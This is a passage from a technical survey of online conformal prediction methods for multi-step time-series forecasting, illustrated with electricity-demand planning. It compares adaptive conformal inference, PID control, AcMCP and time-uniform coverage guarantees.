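Gibbs and Candès argue that mild assumptions about drift would not improve the bound much, because the starting level may be wrong. Suppose the utility has to ask for 95% coverage to get 90%, so the ideal level is 0.05. In their simplified model, starting at 0.1 makes the initial miss probability 4.7 points too high. With $\gamma=0.005$, this excess takes about 146 nights to halve.

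In tests on the volatility of 12 stocks, the forecasting model was refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days. ACI kept coverage within two-year windows about as close to 90% as it would be if misses were independent. With a fixed level, coverage strayed much further on several stocks, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae it collapsed during the 2008 financial crisis.

### The step size

A larger step size gives a tighter bound on the excess miss rate, which is at most $2/T$ with $\gamma=0.1$ instead of $21/T$. But two misses in a row then lower the level from 0.1 to $-0.08$, and the utility has to issue infinite intervals for the next nine nights. The bound is tighter partly because of these intervals, which are useless for planning.

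*Bellman Conformal Inference* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested ACI on stock returns, stock volatility and Google search data. ACI produced a moderate fraction of infinite intervals with $\gamma=0.1$. Lowering $\gamma$ to $0.008$ eliminated them, but coverage over shorter periods strayed further from the target.

In theory, the best step size is proportional to the square root of how fast the ideal level moves, but the utility doesn't know that speed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) therefore introduces DtACI, a method that tunes the step size as results arrive. DtACI has low regret over every time interval of a chosen length, meaning that in each one it does little worse than the best fixed choice in hindsight. This favours quick adaptation but doesn't guarantee 90% coverage in each interval.

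### Adjusting the threshold directly

ACI can produce infinite intervals because it adjusts a percentile. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, instead adjust the threshold $q_t$ itself, in the units of the score:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta(\text{err}_t-\alpha).$$

With $\eta=4$ gigawatt-hours and $\alpha=0.1$, a miss widens the interval by 3.6 on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.4. If scores never exceed 200 and the threshold starts at zero, the excess miss rate is at most $(200+4)/(4T)=51/T$. The utility can run the method without knowing the limit of 200, but needs it to calculate the bound.

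This rule, called quantile tracking, is the first part of conformal PID control, which is named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of an engineering controller. The integral term adds a correction based on the total excess of misses so far. This correction can grow without limit, so the method keeps its long-run guarantee even when the scores have no upper bound. The last term uses a "scorecaster", a second model that predicts the next score from patterns such as seasons, instead of the simple rate of change that an engineer would use.

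The user still has to choose $\eta$. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set it to a tenth of the largest recent score, while *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes a version that scales $\eta$ by the range of recent scores. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several PID controllers with different settings, because no single configuration responds well to every change.

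### What a delay does to the proof

A seven-day forecast can't be checked until a week after it is made. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2024) runs a separate ACI update for each lead time as outcomes arrive. The level for each lead time stays fixed until its first outcome is known.

He states that ACI's guarantees carry over to each lead time, but the limit of 21 excess misses must be raised to allow for the delay. If every forecast misses from the start, with the same $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, the level falls below zero after 23 results. For one-day forecasts, the next interval is infinite and the run of misses ends. For seven-day forecasts, the utility has already issued six more finite intervals, which can all miss too. That makes 29 misses when the target allows 2.9, an excess of about 26.

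In general, the level can fall to about $-h\gamma$ before the delayed results stop lowering it. The number of misses above the target is then at most $\alpha_1/\gamma+h$, or $20+h$ with these settings. Over 1,000 scored forecasts, the miss rate is therefore at most 2.7 points above the target at a lead time of seven days and 12 points above it at 100 days. The long-run guarantee holds for any fixed lead time because the limit on excess misses stays constant as the number of scored forecasts grows.

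Separate updates also let the user choose a different target miss rate for each lead time. Hallberg Szabadváry illustrated this with hourly electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, forecast up to five hours ahead. With a 10% target for every hour, the miss rate was 10.2% at the first hour and 8.7% at the fifth. Raising the fifth hour's target to 30% gave a miss rate of 29.5% and made its intervals 41% narrower. He also warned that setting a minimum level to avoid infinite intervals can break the finite-sample guarantee, because the proof depends on those intervals.

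### Multi-step PID and AcMCP

Wang and Hyndman extend PID control to delayed results. Their multi-step PID method (MPID) sets the threshold for lead time $h$ at origin $t$ as

$$q_{t+h|t}=q^{P}_{t+h|t}+r_t\Big(\sum_{i=h+1}^{t}(\text{err}_{i|i-h}-\alpha)\Big)+\hat s_{t+h|t}.$$

The first term is quantile tracking with the newest available result:

$$q^{P}_{t+h|t}=q^{P}_{t+h-1|t-1}+\eta(\text{err}_{t|t-h}-\alpha).$$

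For a seven-day forecast, the first term rises tonight if tonight's demand fell outside the interval issued a week ago. The second term uses a function $r_t$ to turn the total excess of misses into a correction, which is moderate while the excess is small and becomes large enough to prevent a miss as the excess grows. The third term, $\hat s_{t+h|t}$, is the scorecaster's forecast of the score. It can narrow the intervals when the scores follow a pattern, but otherwise it mainly adds noise.

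The method runs separately for the upper and lower limits, usually with a 5% target for each, so the interval can be wider above the forecast than below it. The limits can also cross, which makes the interval empty. This counts as a miss, and the lower bound on coverage still holds.

Their second method, autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction (AcMCP), changes only the scorecaster, which now averages two forecasts of the coming error. The first comes from a moving-average model fitted to past errors at the same lead time. The model has order $h-1$ because the overlap between forecasts makes their errors correlated for up to $h-1$ steps. The second comes from a regression of the $h$-step error on errors at shorter lead times from the same origin. Those errors are also unknown when the utility issues the forecast, so the regression uses predictions of them.

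Wang and Hyndman motivate this design by expanding the errors of an optimal forecast in terms of shorter-lead errors and later shocks. The expansion is exact for a linear autoregressive process with known future inputs. For nonlinear processes, they bound the remainder using the curvature and the size of the earlier errors. The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on this approximation.

The scorecaster probably contributes less than the design suggests. In a moving-average model of order $h-1$, errors more than $h-1$ steps apart are uncorrelated. The newest known error is $h$ steps before the one being predicted, so the forecast is just the model's average error. The regression's inputs have the same limitation, so AcMCP's third term seems to be mainly a correction for average bias. This fits the earlier result that nothing known at the origin can predict the error of an optimal forecast. Some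 of AcMCP's advantage over MPID may come from a less noisy scorecaster rather than from the dependence between lead times.

### The cost of waiting

Let $n$ be the number of scored forecasts at lead time $h$. For one limit of the interval, Wang and Hyndman prove that the miss rate differs from its target by at most

$$\frac{c\,g(n)+h}{n}.$$

The constant $c$ and the function $g$ determine how many excess misses can accumulate before the second term prevents the next one. For the bound to go to zero, $g$ must grow more slowly than $n$.

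The $h$ arises because the utility sets the threshold for day $T$ on day $T-h$. If the excess had reached the tolerance by then, the threshold was large enough to prevent a miss, so the excess can't grow on day $T$. If the excess was below the tolerance, only $h$ results have arrived since, and each adds less than one miss. The excess is therefore never more than $h$ above the tolerance.

With $n=1{,}000$ scored forecasts, the delay term $h/n$ is 0.7 percentage points at seven days and 10 points at 100 days. An interval with two limits can lose twice as much coverage, so the delay alone can reduce coverage by up to 1.4 points at seven days and 20 points at 100 days. Reducing the delay term to one point per limit at 100 days would take 10,000 scored forecasts, or about 27 years of nightly forecasting.

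The other term, $c\,g(n)/n$, may be larger at short lead times. In their experiments, Wang and Hyndman use the tangent function proposed by Angelopoulos and colleagues, $r_t(x)=K_I\tan\big(x\log t/(t\,C_{\text{sat}})\big)$, which becomes infinite once the excess is large enough. If the scores have no known bound, the term is about $1.57\,C_{\text{sat}}/\log n$, which falls only from $0.23\,C_{\text{sat}}$ at $n=1{,}000$ to $0.14\,C_{\text{sat}}$ at $n=100{,}000$. Unless the user chooses a very small $C_{\text{sat}}$, this guarantee improves slowly even without a delay.

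These bounds apply to each lead time separately, but the proof works for any score that becomes known after a fixed delay. The utility could therefore give each week one score, such as its largest scaled error, and count the week as a miss if any day falls outside the band. The same argument with $h=7$ then guarantees long-run joint coverage.

### Results by lead time

Wang and Hyndman tested their methods with a 90% target. In the first simulation, they forecast a stationary autoregressive series of 5,000 points up to three steps ahead. AcMCP's coverage was between 89.9% and 90.0% at all three lead times, and it stayed close to the target within windows of 500 forecasts. Its average interval widths were 3.55, 4.68 and 4.86 at one, two and three steps ahead. Ideal intervals for this process would have widths of 3.29, 4.21 and 4.24. AcMCP's were 8%, 11% and 15% wider, which is roughly how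 much width adapting adds when the process doesn't change.

Leaving out the scorecaster made little difference for most of the plotted period. In a nonlinear simulation, AcMCP's intervals were generally narrower than MPID's two steps ahead but wider three steps ahead.

One test used daily electricity demand in Victoria from 2012 to 2014, with two years of data for training and 100 observations for calibration. AcMCP's intervals were narrower than MPID's at every lead time, by 18.94% at three days and 22.29% at seven. AcMCP's coverage was between 89% and 91% at most lead times, but was 94.8% at five days. The multi-step versions of split conformal prediction, weighted conformal prediction and ACI often covered too little after September 2014.

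The test period had only about 260 days. With seven-day forecasts and two limits, the delay term alone allows coverage to fall by more than 5 points, so the observed coverage was much better than the theory guaranteed.

They also forecast monthly spending on eating out in Victoria up to 12 months ahead. AcMCP's intervals were again narrower than MPID's at every lead time. The multi-step versions of split conformal prediction, weighted conformal prediction and ACI all fell below 90% coverage at lead times of eight months or more.

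ACI did better with a larger step size, which Wang and Hyndman chose for each data set so that ACI's one-step coverage varied about as much as AcMCP's. They used the test data to choose it, which favours ACI. The table shows selected lead times, with local coverage measured in rolling windows.

| Data | Lead time | Coverage, tuned ACI | Coverage, AcMCP | Lowest local coverage, tuned ACI | Lowest local coverage, AcMCP | AcMCP median width as share of tuned ACI's |
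|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 days | 90.6% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 93% |
| Electricity | 4 days | 90.9% | 90.9% | 86.0% | 88.0% | 117% |
| Electricity | 5 days | 91.2% | 94.8% | 87.0% | 91.0% | 82% |
| Electricity | 7 days | 90.2% | 89.8% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 134% |
| Eating out | 1 month | 92.2% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 97% |
| Eating out | 6 months | 91.6% | 90.9% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 142% |
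| Eating out | 9 months | 86.1% | 89.8% | 68.3% | 86.7% | 104% |
| Eating out | 12 months | 85.5% | 91.6% | 68.3% | 83.3% | 164% |

For electricity forecasts seven days ahead, tuned ACI's typical interval was much narrower than AcMCP's, but its average interval was wider because a few were extremely wide. Wang and Hyndman replaced infinite limits with ones based on the largest past error in 12% to 89% of tuned ACI's intervals, depending on the data set and lead time. For the eating-out data, AcMCP had much better local coverage at long lead times but needed wider intervals. The results support AcMCP over MPID more clearly than over a well-tuned ACI.

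Unknown future inputs also add error. A demand forecast for next Sunday, for example, usually needs a temperature forecast. In another simulation, Wang and Hyndman replaced known future inputs with forecasts. AcMCP's coverage stayed near 90%, but its three-step intervals became 8% wider when the inputs varied little and 97% wider when they varied a lot.

### Choosing the levels together

The methods so far adjust each lead time using its own misses. *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (Li, Menacho and Rodríguez, 2025) adds a step that chooses the levels for all lead times together. The method, O2CP, starts from the levels that an online method such as ACI would use and allows a limited range around each one. For example, if the starting level is 0.1 and the relative radius is one half, O2CP can choose any value between 0.05 and 0.15.

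This freedom doesn't affect long-run coverage, because the telescoping sum uses the original level $\alpha_t$ rather than the value O2CP chooses. Misses still lower $\alpha_t$ and hits raise it. The allowed range shrinks as $\alpha_t$ approaches zero, and once $\alpha_t$ is zero or below, O2CP has to issue an infinite interval, as ACI would.

To choose levels within the ranges, O2CP measures how hard past outcomes were to cover. For each past forecast and lead time, it finds the largest miscoverage level at which the interval would still have contained the outcome. It then gives more weight to past forecasts that resemble the current one and chooses levels close to the 10% quantile of these values at each lead time, with a penalty for paths on which more than 10% of outcomes would fall outside their intervals. This uses the dependence between lead times, but the guarantee still applies to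 each lead time separately.

Li and colleagues tested O2CP on five data sets. Adding it to ACI reduced the average size of the prediction sets by 16% for car trajectories and 10% for influenza hospitalisations. The reduction was only 1–2% for weather and cyclone tracks, and the size did not change for electricity demand. When they added it to PID control, the sets became slightly larger for cyclones but 8% smaller for electricity.

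O2CP also had mixed results against AcMCP. For cyclones, AcMCP's prediction sets were about twice as large as O2CP's. For electricity, AcMCP's intervals were almost the same width as those of ACI with O2CP, but its coverage differed from the target by an average of 1.6 points across eleven target levels, compared with 5.7 for ACI with O2CP.

Li and colleagues also froze the updates that respond to misses, and the results were similar, so the improvement seems to come from the optimisation and from using similar past forecasts. The long-run guarantee still depends on the updates, but these experiments may have been too short for them to matter much.

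### Why Bellman conformal inference covers only one step

Bellman conformal inference, developed by Yang and colleagues, also uses forecasts for several lead times. Each evening it plans the levels for the next few days, balancing the expected widths of the intervals against the expected misses. If Wednesday's forecast is unusually uncertain, for example, the method can allow a higher chance of a miss that day and use wider intervals on days when reducing that chance adds less width.

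The utility then issues only tomorrow's interval, discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one the next evening. A miss increases the weight on coverage in the next plan, and if this weight gets too large, the next interval is infinite. For any $K$ consecutive forecasts, the miss rate therefore differs from the target by at most $(c+1)/(cK)$, where $c$ is the step size relative to the maximum weight. For $c=0.1$, this bound is $11/K$.

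This guarantee covers only one-step intervals because only their misses affect the plan. The forecaster's three-day interval could miss every time without triggering a correction. Poor long-range forecasts make the plan less efficient but don't affect the next-day guarantee.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, planning three steps ahead gave shorter intervals than ACI when the original forecasts were poorly calibrated, but longer ones when the forecasts were already well calibrated, as for stock volatility. Planning seven to nine steps ahead narrowed the intervals only slightly more and made as many as 5–6% of them infinite on some data. Wang and Hyndman suggest extending the approach to intervals at several lead times, but nobody has yet proved a coverage guarantee for that version.

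### Clustered misses

A method can meet its long-run coverage target even if its misses cluster in the worst possible period. If the utility issues 1,000 intervals and 100 of them miss, long-run coverage is 90% whether the misses are spread over three years or occur on 100 consecutive nights.

ACI limits such clusters, but the limit is loose after a calm period. Suppose demand gets steadily easier to predict and the one-day intervals don't miss for a year. With $\gamma=0.005$, the level rises from 0.1 to about 0.28, which makes the intervals narrower. If demand then becomes erratic, as many as 63 intervals in a row can miss before the level falls below zero. The miss rate over all 428 nights would then be 14.7%, which is within ACI's bound.

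When results are delayed, the run of misses can last $h-1$ nights longer, reaching 69 misses for seven-day forecasts and 92 for thirty-day forecasts. These are worst cases. Real runs are usually much shorter because the new large errors enter the calibration set and widen the intervals. Still, the calculation shows that good past coverage can leave the utility more exposed when conditions change.

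The guarantee for AcMCP is also weak over short periods. Wang and Hyndman bound the miss rate within any window by adding the bounds on total excess at the window's start and end, then dividing by the window's length. For a window of 100 seven-day forecasts in the middle of a record, the delay alone adds 14 percentage points to this bound for each limit of the prediction interval. A longer record doesn't reduce this, because the window still contains only 100 forecasts.

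Such clusters occurred in forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. Angelopoulos and colleagues examined four-week-ahead forecasts from the ensemble that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. Its 80% intervals missed in eight out of ten weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21, because the ensemble kept predicting too few deaths. With PID control, three of the ten intervals missed. The scorecaster used data from all 50 states, so it could learn from similar errors elsewhere. A method that used only California's misses would have had to wait four weeks to learn whether each forecast had missed.

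Clusters are dangerous for the utility when they coincide with high demand, as in a heat wave. Wang and Hyndman therefore advise planners to check how often demand exceeded the upper limit during past high-demand periods, and by how much, before using the intervals to set reserves.

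## Can a guarantee hold at every moment of monitoring?

Planners who follow this advice will check the record repeatedly and act when it looks bad, so they need a time-uniform guarantee. Joint coverage is different because it applies to all the lead times of a single forecast. For example, a utility's band could have a 90% chance of containing the whole coming week on any given Sunday, but the utility could still lack a valid way to judge the band on the Sunday when its record looks worst.

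### Betting against the forecaster

Time-uniform guarantees build on fair games. Suppose the utility claims that each of its one-day intervals misses with probability at most 10%, given everything known when it issues the interval. A sceptical manager starts with 1 euro. Every evening she bets a tenth of her capital, at odds of nine to one, that the next interval will miss. A miss multiplies her capital by 1.9, and a hit multiplies it by 0.9. If the utility's claim is true, her expected capital never rises above 1 euro.

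She therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros. If the chance were higher, she could stop at 20 and expect to finish with more than 1 euro, which is impossible in a fair game. This bound, called Ville's inequality, covers all future nights together, so the manager can check her capital every night and reject the claim the first time it reaches 20. If the true miss rate is 20%, her capital typically takes about 70 nights to get there.

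Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use such bets to evaluate weather forecasts. They describe a forecaster who plans to test a new model after one year. If she notices a strong bias after six months, an ordinary test run then is no longer valid. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year and cancel out, so the planned test does not detect it. With bets, she can reject the model as soon as the capital is large enough.

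A confidence sequence turns these tests into an estimate. The manager bets separately against every possible miss rate, and discards a rate once the capital from betting against it reaches 20. There is at most a 5% chance that she ever discards the true rate, so with at least 95% probability the remaining rates include it at every moment.

The miss probability may also change from night to night. Let $\nu_t$ be the true miss rate of the interval for night $t$, meaning its probability of missing given everything known beforehand, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if it misses and 0 if not. The difference $\nu_t-\text{err}_t$ then has an expected value of zero given the past, however the process changes. Such differences form a martingale difference sequence. A confidence sequence supplies a margin $M_t$, measured in misses, such that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

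$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\nu_s\ \le\ \sum_{s=1}^{t}\text{err}_s+M_t\qquad\text{for every }t.$$

A margin that holds at every moment is wider than one for a single date. Suppose 100 of 1,000 intervals have missed. With $\delta=0.05$, one common formula gives a margin of about 53 misses, which puts the upper limit on the average true miss rate at 15.3%. An ordinary 95% upper limit for a date fixed in advance would be 11.6%. With 1,000 misses in 10,000 intervals, the limits are 11.4% for every moment and 10.5% for a fixed date.

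### Independent data

Suppose first that the utility's Wednesday errors are independent draws from one distribution. The utility adds each new error to its calibration set and stops when the interval is narrow enough for planning. It is then more likely to stop when the threshold happens to be too low, so the interval it keeps will contain the outcome less often than the target rate, even though split conformal prediction is valid for any number of errors fixed in advance.

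Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, construct sets that remain valid under any stopping rule. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the set issued at time $t$ contains a fresh, independent outcome. They prove that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ at every possible random time $T$ exactly when

$$E\Big[\min_{t\ge1}p_t\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

One direction holds because the coverage at any time is at least the minimum over all times. For the other direction, let $T$ be the time at which coverage is lowest. A method that is valid at every random time is also valid at $T$.

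This condition is stricter than a manager needs. Choosing the worst time to stop requires knowing the true distribution and the whole future stream, so a weaker guarantee might be enough for stopping rules that people could follow.

To meet the condition, the method uses a higher quantile of the past scores than split conformal prediction does. The user divides a total budget of 1 among all future times, and intervals at times with a larger share need less extra width. A user who expects to stop after about 100 observations can assign most of the budget to times around then.

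A second version gives a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, every set in the stream has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. One way to get this guarantee is to use a confidence sequence for the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the scores. With $\alpha=\delta=0.1$ and 1,000 scores, the closed formula takes the 945th smallest score instead of the usual 901st. It gives no finite interval until there are 247 scores, which is almost five years of weekly data. By 100,000 scores, it uses roughly the 90.4% quantile, so the extra width nearly disappears.

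Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla tested the first version on 100 simulated streams of 100,000 standard normal observations. They recorded the lowest coverage of any set in each stream, then averaged these minimums across the streams.

| Target | Split conformal | Time-uniform conformal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.8% | 89.0% |
| 85% | 76.8% | 83.6% |
| 80% | 68.4% | 81.1% |

The new method did much better, but at two of the three targets it fell slightly short of its guarantee. At the 90% target, the lowest coverage appears to have varied between streams with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which makes the standard error about 0.35 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain a one-point gap.

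An error in the proof may contribute to the shortfall. The proof uses an inequality for the lower tail of a Beta distribution, and one term seems to have the wrong sign for coverage targets above 50%. For example, the chance that the largest of nine uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 is below 0.75 is $0.75^9$, or 7.5%, but the inequality limits it to 0.06%. The term hardly matters in long records, but it makes early thresholds too low. With the experiment's settings and a 90% target, reversing the sign would delay the first finite prediction set from about observation 110 to nearly 800. The suspected error doesn't explain why the method met the 80% target. The PAC version does not depend on this inequality.

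Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla classified 4,601 real emails as spam or not spam. The time-uniform sets reached their coverage target but contained both labels more often than ordinary conformal sets did, at least until more data arrived.

They also tested a version that updates its scoring rule as data arrive, using a simulated stream whose mean jumped by one standard deviation halfway through. Coverage dropped at the jump and later recovered. Their theorems require independent data from a single distribution, so they don't cover this case.

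### Why no single interval can be safe from a sudden change

When its data change over time, the utility might hope for a 95% probability that every interval it ever issues has a true miss rate of at most 10%. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that no method can guarantee this with bounded intervals unless it assumes something about the changes.

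To prove this, let $K$ be large enough that tonight's interval almost certainly lies between $-K$ and $K$. Now consider a second process that is identical up to tonight, but in which tomorrow's outcome is above $K$. The method has the same data in both cases, so it issues the same interval, which almost certainly misses in the second case. For any small $\varepsilon$, the second process can give the interval a true miss rate of at least $1-\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

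Electricity demand has a physical maximum, so the utility could issue a bounded interval that includes every possible value, but such an interval would be useless for planning. The result also doesn't rule out per-interval guarantees under stronger assumptions. It is enough for the data to be independent, as above, or for the user to know exactly how a shift changes the distribution.

### Controlling the average instead

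A single surprise has little effect on an average over many nights. Fang therefore aims to keep the running average of the true miss rates at or below $\alpha$ at every moment, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$P\Big(\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\nu_s\le\alpha\ \text{ for every }t\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) almost provides a guarantee at every moment of monitoring, because it always limits the number of excess misses (to 21 with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$). But the limit applies to actual misses, which may be fewer than the true miss rates would predict, and it allows some excess while the method adapts.

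Fang's update corrects for both. Each ACI level equals $\alpha$ plus $\gamma$ times the number of misses still available under the target. Fang subtracts the confidence margin $M_t$ and a fixed buffer $B$ from that number:

$$\eta_{t+1}=\alpha+\gamma\Big(\alpha t-\sum_{s=1}^{t}\text{err}_s-M_t-B\Big).$$

The utility uses $\eta_{t+1}$ in place of ACI's level, so zero or below still gives an infinite interval.

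Let $A_t$ be the number of misses so far plus $M_t$, and let $c$ be the most that $A_t$ can rise in one night. Fang sets the buffer $B$ to at least $\alpha/\gamma-\alpha+c$. The interval for night $t$ is finite only if the level is positive, and with this buffer a positive level implies that $A_{t-1}<\alpha t-c$. So $A_t$ stays below $\alpha t$ even after a miss. An infinite interval can't miss, and $A_t$ stays the same. So $A_t$ never exceeds $\alpha t$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ it is at least as large as the sum of the true miss rates.

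Some infinite intervals are unavoidable at the start. If the first finite interval is certain to miss on night $t$, the average true miss rate is $1/t$, which is above $\alpha$ for any $t$ below $1/\alpha$. Fang shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any method with this guarantee must issue infinite intervals before night $1/\alpha$, which covers the first nine nights for a 10% target.

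Fang's own method takes much longer to produce a finite interval. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and the margin that gave the narrowest intervals in his simulations, $c$ is about 15.5, and the utility gets its first finite interval on night 155. That interval raises the margin from zero to 14.5 misses, so the next one doesn't come until about night 300. The level then starts near zero and, with $\gamma=0.005$, rises by only 0.0005 a night, which makes the first finite intervals very wide.

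The utility could shorten this wait by first running the procedure on its three-year record in time order, using only the information available on each past night and settings chosen beforehand. The initial infinite intervals could then occur during this replay, before the utility issues any live forecasts. The guaranteed average would cover the replayed nights as well as the live ones.

### Simulations and recent windows

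A running average over ten years can hide a bad month, so Fang extends the method to rolling averages over recent nights. The sum of the true miss rates in a window is the total up to its end minus the total up to its start. Both totals are uncertain, so the method must allow a margin for each. Before issuing a finite interval, it also checks that a miss would not push any later window above its target.

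In his main simulation, Fang forecast a linear autoregressive series one step ahead for 10,000 steps, with $\alpha=\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.01$. At step 4,000, the mean of the noise jumped by two standard deviations. At step 7,000, the mean returned to zero, the noise became three times as large, and one regression coefficient changed sign. The forecaster used the latest 2,000 observations, half for fitting and half for calibration. Because Fang knew the process, he could calculate the true miss rate of every interval.

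The table shows the highest average true miss rate each method reached during a run, as a median over 500 runs. The widths exclude infinite intervals.

| Average over | Method | Highest average miss rate | Infinite, steps 1–4,000 | Infinite, after step 7,000 | Width, steps 1–4,000 | Width, after step 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | Split conformal | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | 3.93 | 13.16 |
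| Whole record | ACI | 5.9% | 0% | 2% | 3.94 | 14.75 |
| Whole record | Fang | 3.9% | 16% | 3% | 4.21 | 15.07 |
| Latest half | ACI | 6.7% | 0% | 2% | 3.94 | 14.75 |
| Latest half | Fang | 2.5% | 46% | 7% | 4.91 | 16.64 |
| Latest 500 steps | ACI | 7.5% | 0% | 2% | 3.94 | 14.75 |
| Latest 500 steps | Fang | 0.1% | 96% | 96% | 5.19 | 18.70 |

Fang's method stayed below 5% in every run. For the average over the whole record, its finite intervals were only modestly wider than ACI's after the start, by 7% before the first shift and 2% after the second. Infinite intervals made up 16% of the total, which is close to the share expected from the start-up calculation, since with a 5% target regular finite intervals can begin only at about step 600.

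ACI also came close, with its highest average typically less than one percentage point above the target. Some of this excess may come from the first few steps, when one interval makes up a large part of the average. Fang's method avoids that problem by issuing infinite intervals.

The approach breaks down with a fixed window of 500 steps. A 5% target allows 25 misses per window, but the two margins alone soon exceed 25 and keep growing. The method must then treat every finite interval as a possible miss, so it issues at most about 25 finite intervals in any 500 steps. All 25 could miss without violating the guarantee, because the infinite intervals count as zero misses. The miss rate among finite intervals is therefore also worth tracking, especially when infinite ones are common.

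A better formula for the margin wouldn't solve this. Over unlimited time, some window of 500 will contain few misses by luck even though its true miss rates are high, so a low count can't guarantee low miss rates in every window. The law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far random sums eventually stray, implies that the margin must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt t$. The window must grow faster than the margin for the loss to fade. Fang recommends averaging over the whole record where possible, and otherwise using a window that covers a fixed share of the record or grows like $t^{0.9}$. A window of fixed length can work only if monitoring ends after a limited time.

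### What changes when forecasts overlap

Fang's results are for one-step forecasts. When the utility issues a seven-day forecast every evening, the same heat wave can affect several forecasts. The forecast for Friday may have had a true miss rate of 10% when the utility issued it, but the rate is much higher once the forecast for Thursday has missed.

The differences $\nu-\text{err}$ are then no longer a martingale difference sequence in the order results arrive. In betting terms, a bettor with several open bets can see how some are going and stop at a favourable moment.

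The standard remedy is to split the forecasts into groups and play a separate game for each. The utility's nightly seven-day forecasts form seven groups, one for each weekday of issue. Within each group, the result of one forecast is known before the utility issues the next, so each game is fair by itself. For a general lead time $h$, group $k$ contains the forecasts issued on nights $k$, $k+h$, $k+2h$ and so on. Arnold and colleagues use this split to test calibration, and *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) uses it to test which of two forecasters is better.

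The same split gives a time-uniform bound on miss rates. What follows is a derivation from these ingredients, not a published theorem. Give each group its own confidence sequence with error probability $\delta/h$. The chance that any of the $h$ sequences ever fails is then at most $\delta$. Number the forecasts in the order of issue, and let $n_k$ be the number of scored forecasts in group $k$ when the first $n$ have been scored. Adding up the groups gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

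$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nu_i\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{err}_i+\sum_{k=1}^{h}M^{(k)}_{n_k}(\delta/h)\qquad\text{for every }n,$$

where $M^{(k)}$ is the margin for group $k$. The bound needs no assumption about drift or about how strongly the overlapping errors depend on each other. It also gives a separate bound for each group, so the utility could check whether its Sunday forecasts are worse than the others.

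Each group contains $n/h$ forecasts, so its margin grows roughly like $\sqrt{n/h}$. The sum of the $h$ margins grows like $\sqrt{hn}$, with a further logarithmic factor from dividing $\delta$ among the groups. The next table gives the total margin per forecast in percentage points, using the formula from the earlier example with $\delta=0.05$ and a steady miss rate of 10%.

| Lead time | 1,000 forecasts | 10,000 forecasts | 100,000 forecasts |
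|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 24.5 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 87 | 15 | 3.2 |

Collecting 10,000 results takes 27 years with nightly forecasts but 14 months with hourly ones, so an hourly forecaster could use this bound at a lead time of seven hours.

The factor of $\sqrt h$ is unavoidable without further assumptions. If each event decides seven consecutive forecasts, those seven all hit or all miss, so 1,000 forecasts contain about as much information as 143 independent ones. The logarithmic factor and the constants could probably be smaller. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* describes finding a tight confidence sequence for the difference between two forecasters at longer lead times as an open problem.

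Tests can combine the groups slightly more efficiently. A manager with seven accounts can't average them and stop when the average reaches 20, because the accounts update on different days and she could exploit the open bets. Arnold and colleagues show that the average is valid if she also includes the results from the $h-1$ nights after her decision. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) points out that this discards information during the wait. In its simulation at a lead time of three steps, the plain average grew faster than the measures that are valid without waiting.

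To stop at once, the manager can average the highest value each account has reached and multiply the required amount by $e\log h$. At a lead time of seven days, that average must reach about 106 euros instead of 20. Under the simpler rule of dividing $\delta$ by seven, one account must reach 140 euros. The difference matters more at long lead times. At 100 days, the required amount is multiplied by about 12.5 under the averaging rule and by 100 under the simpler one.

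Each account also grows more slowly, because it gets only one bet a week. With a true miss rate of 20% and the same bets as before, a typical account takes about 112 weeks to reach 140 euros. The fastest of the seven will probably get there much sooner, but still far later than the 70 nights for one-day forecasts.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* tested methods for correcting weather forecasts one to five days ahead. For one pair of methods in Frankfurt, the combined capital was above 100 at a lead time of one day and 1.8 at five days. This decline may also reflect a smaller real difference between the methods at longer lead times. The paper also warns that when a seasonal pattern has the same period as the lead time, as in seven-day forecasts of weekly demand patterns, one method may win in a single group without being better overall.

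The utility could also use these margins to adapt Fang's update to longer lead times. Before issuing a finite interval, it would have to allow for a miss by that interval and by every earlier finite interval whose outcome is still unknown. This is again a derivation, and the start-up period looks prohibitively long. For nightly seven-day forecasts with a 10% target, the seven starting margins add up to 139 misses. The target allows that many only after 1,390 nights, or almost four years, and the utility would have to wait even longer to issue finite intervals regularly.

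If the utility instead issues its seven-day forecast only on Sundays and gives each week a single score, it knows each week's result before it makes the next forecast. Fang's one-step theorem then applies, with weeks in place of nights, and would control the average joint miss rate at every moment of monitoring, even under drift. But with the same settings as before, regular finite bands could begin only after about 300 weeks, or nearly six years.

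## How do interval width and coverage change as lead time grows?

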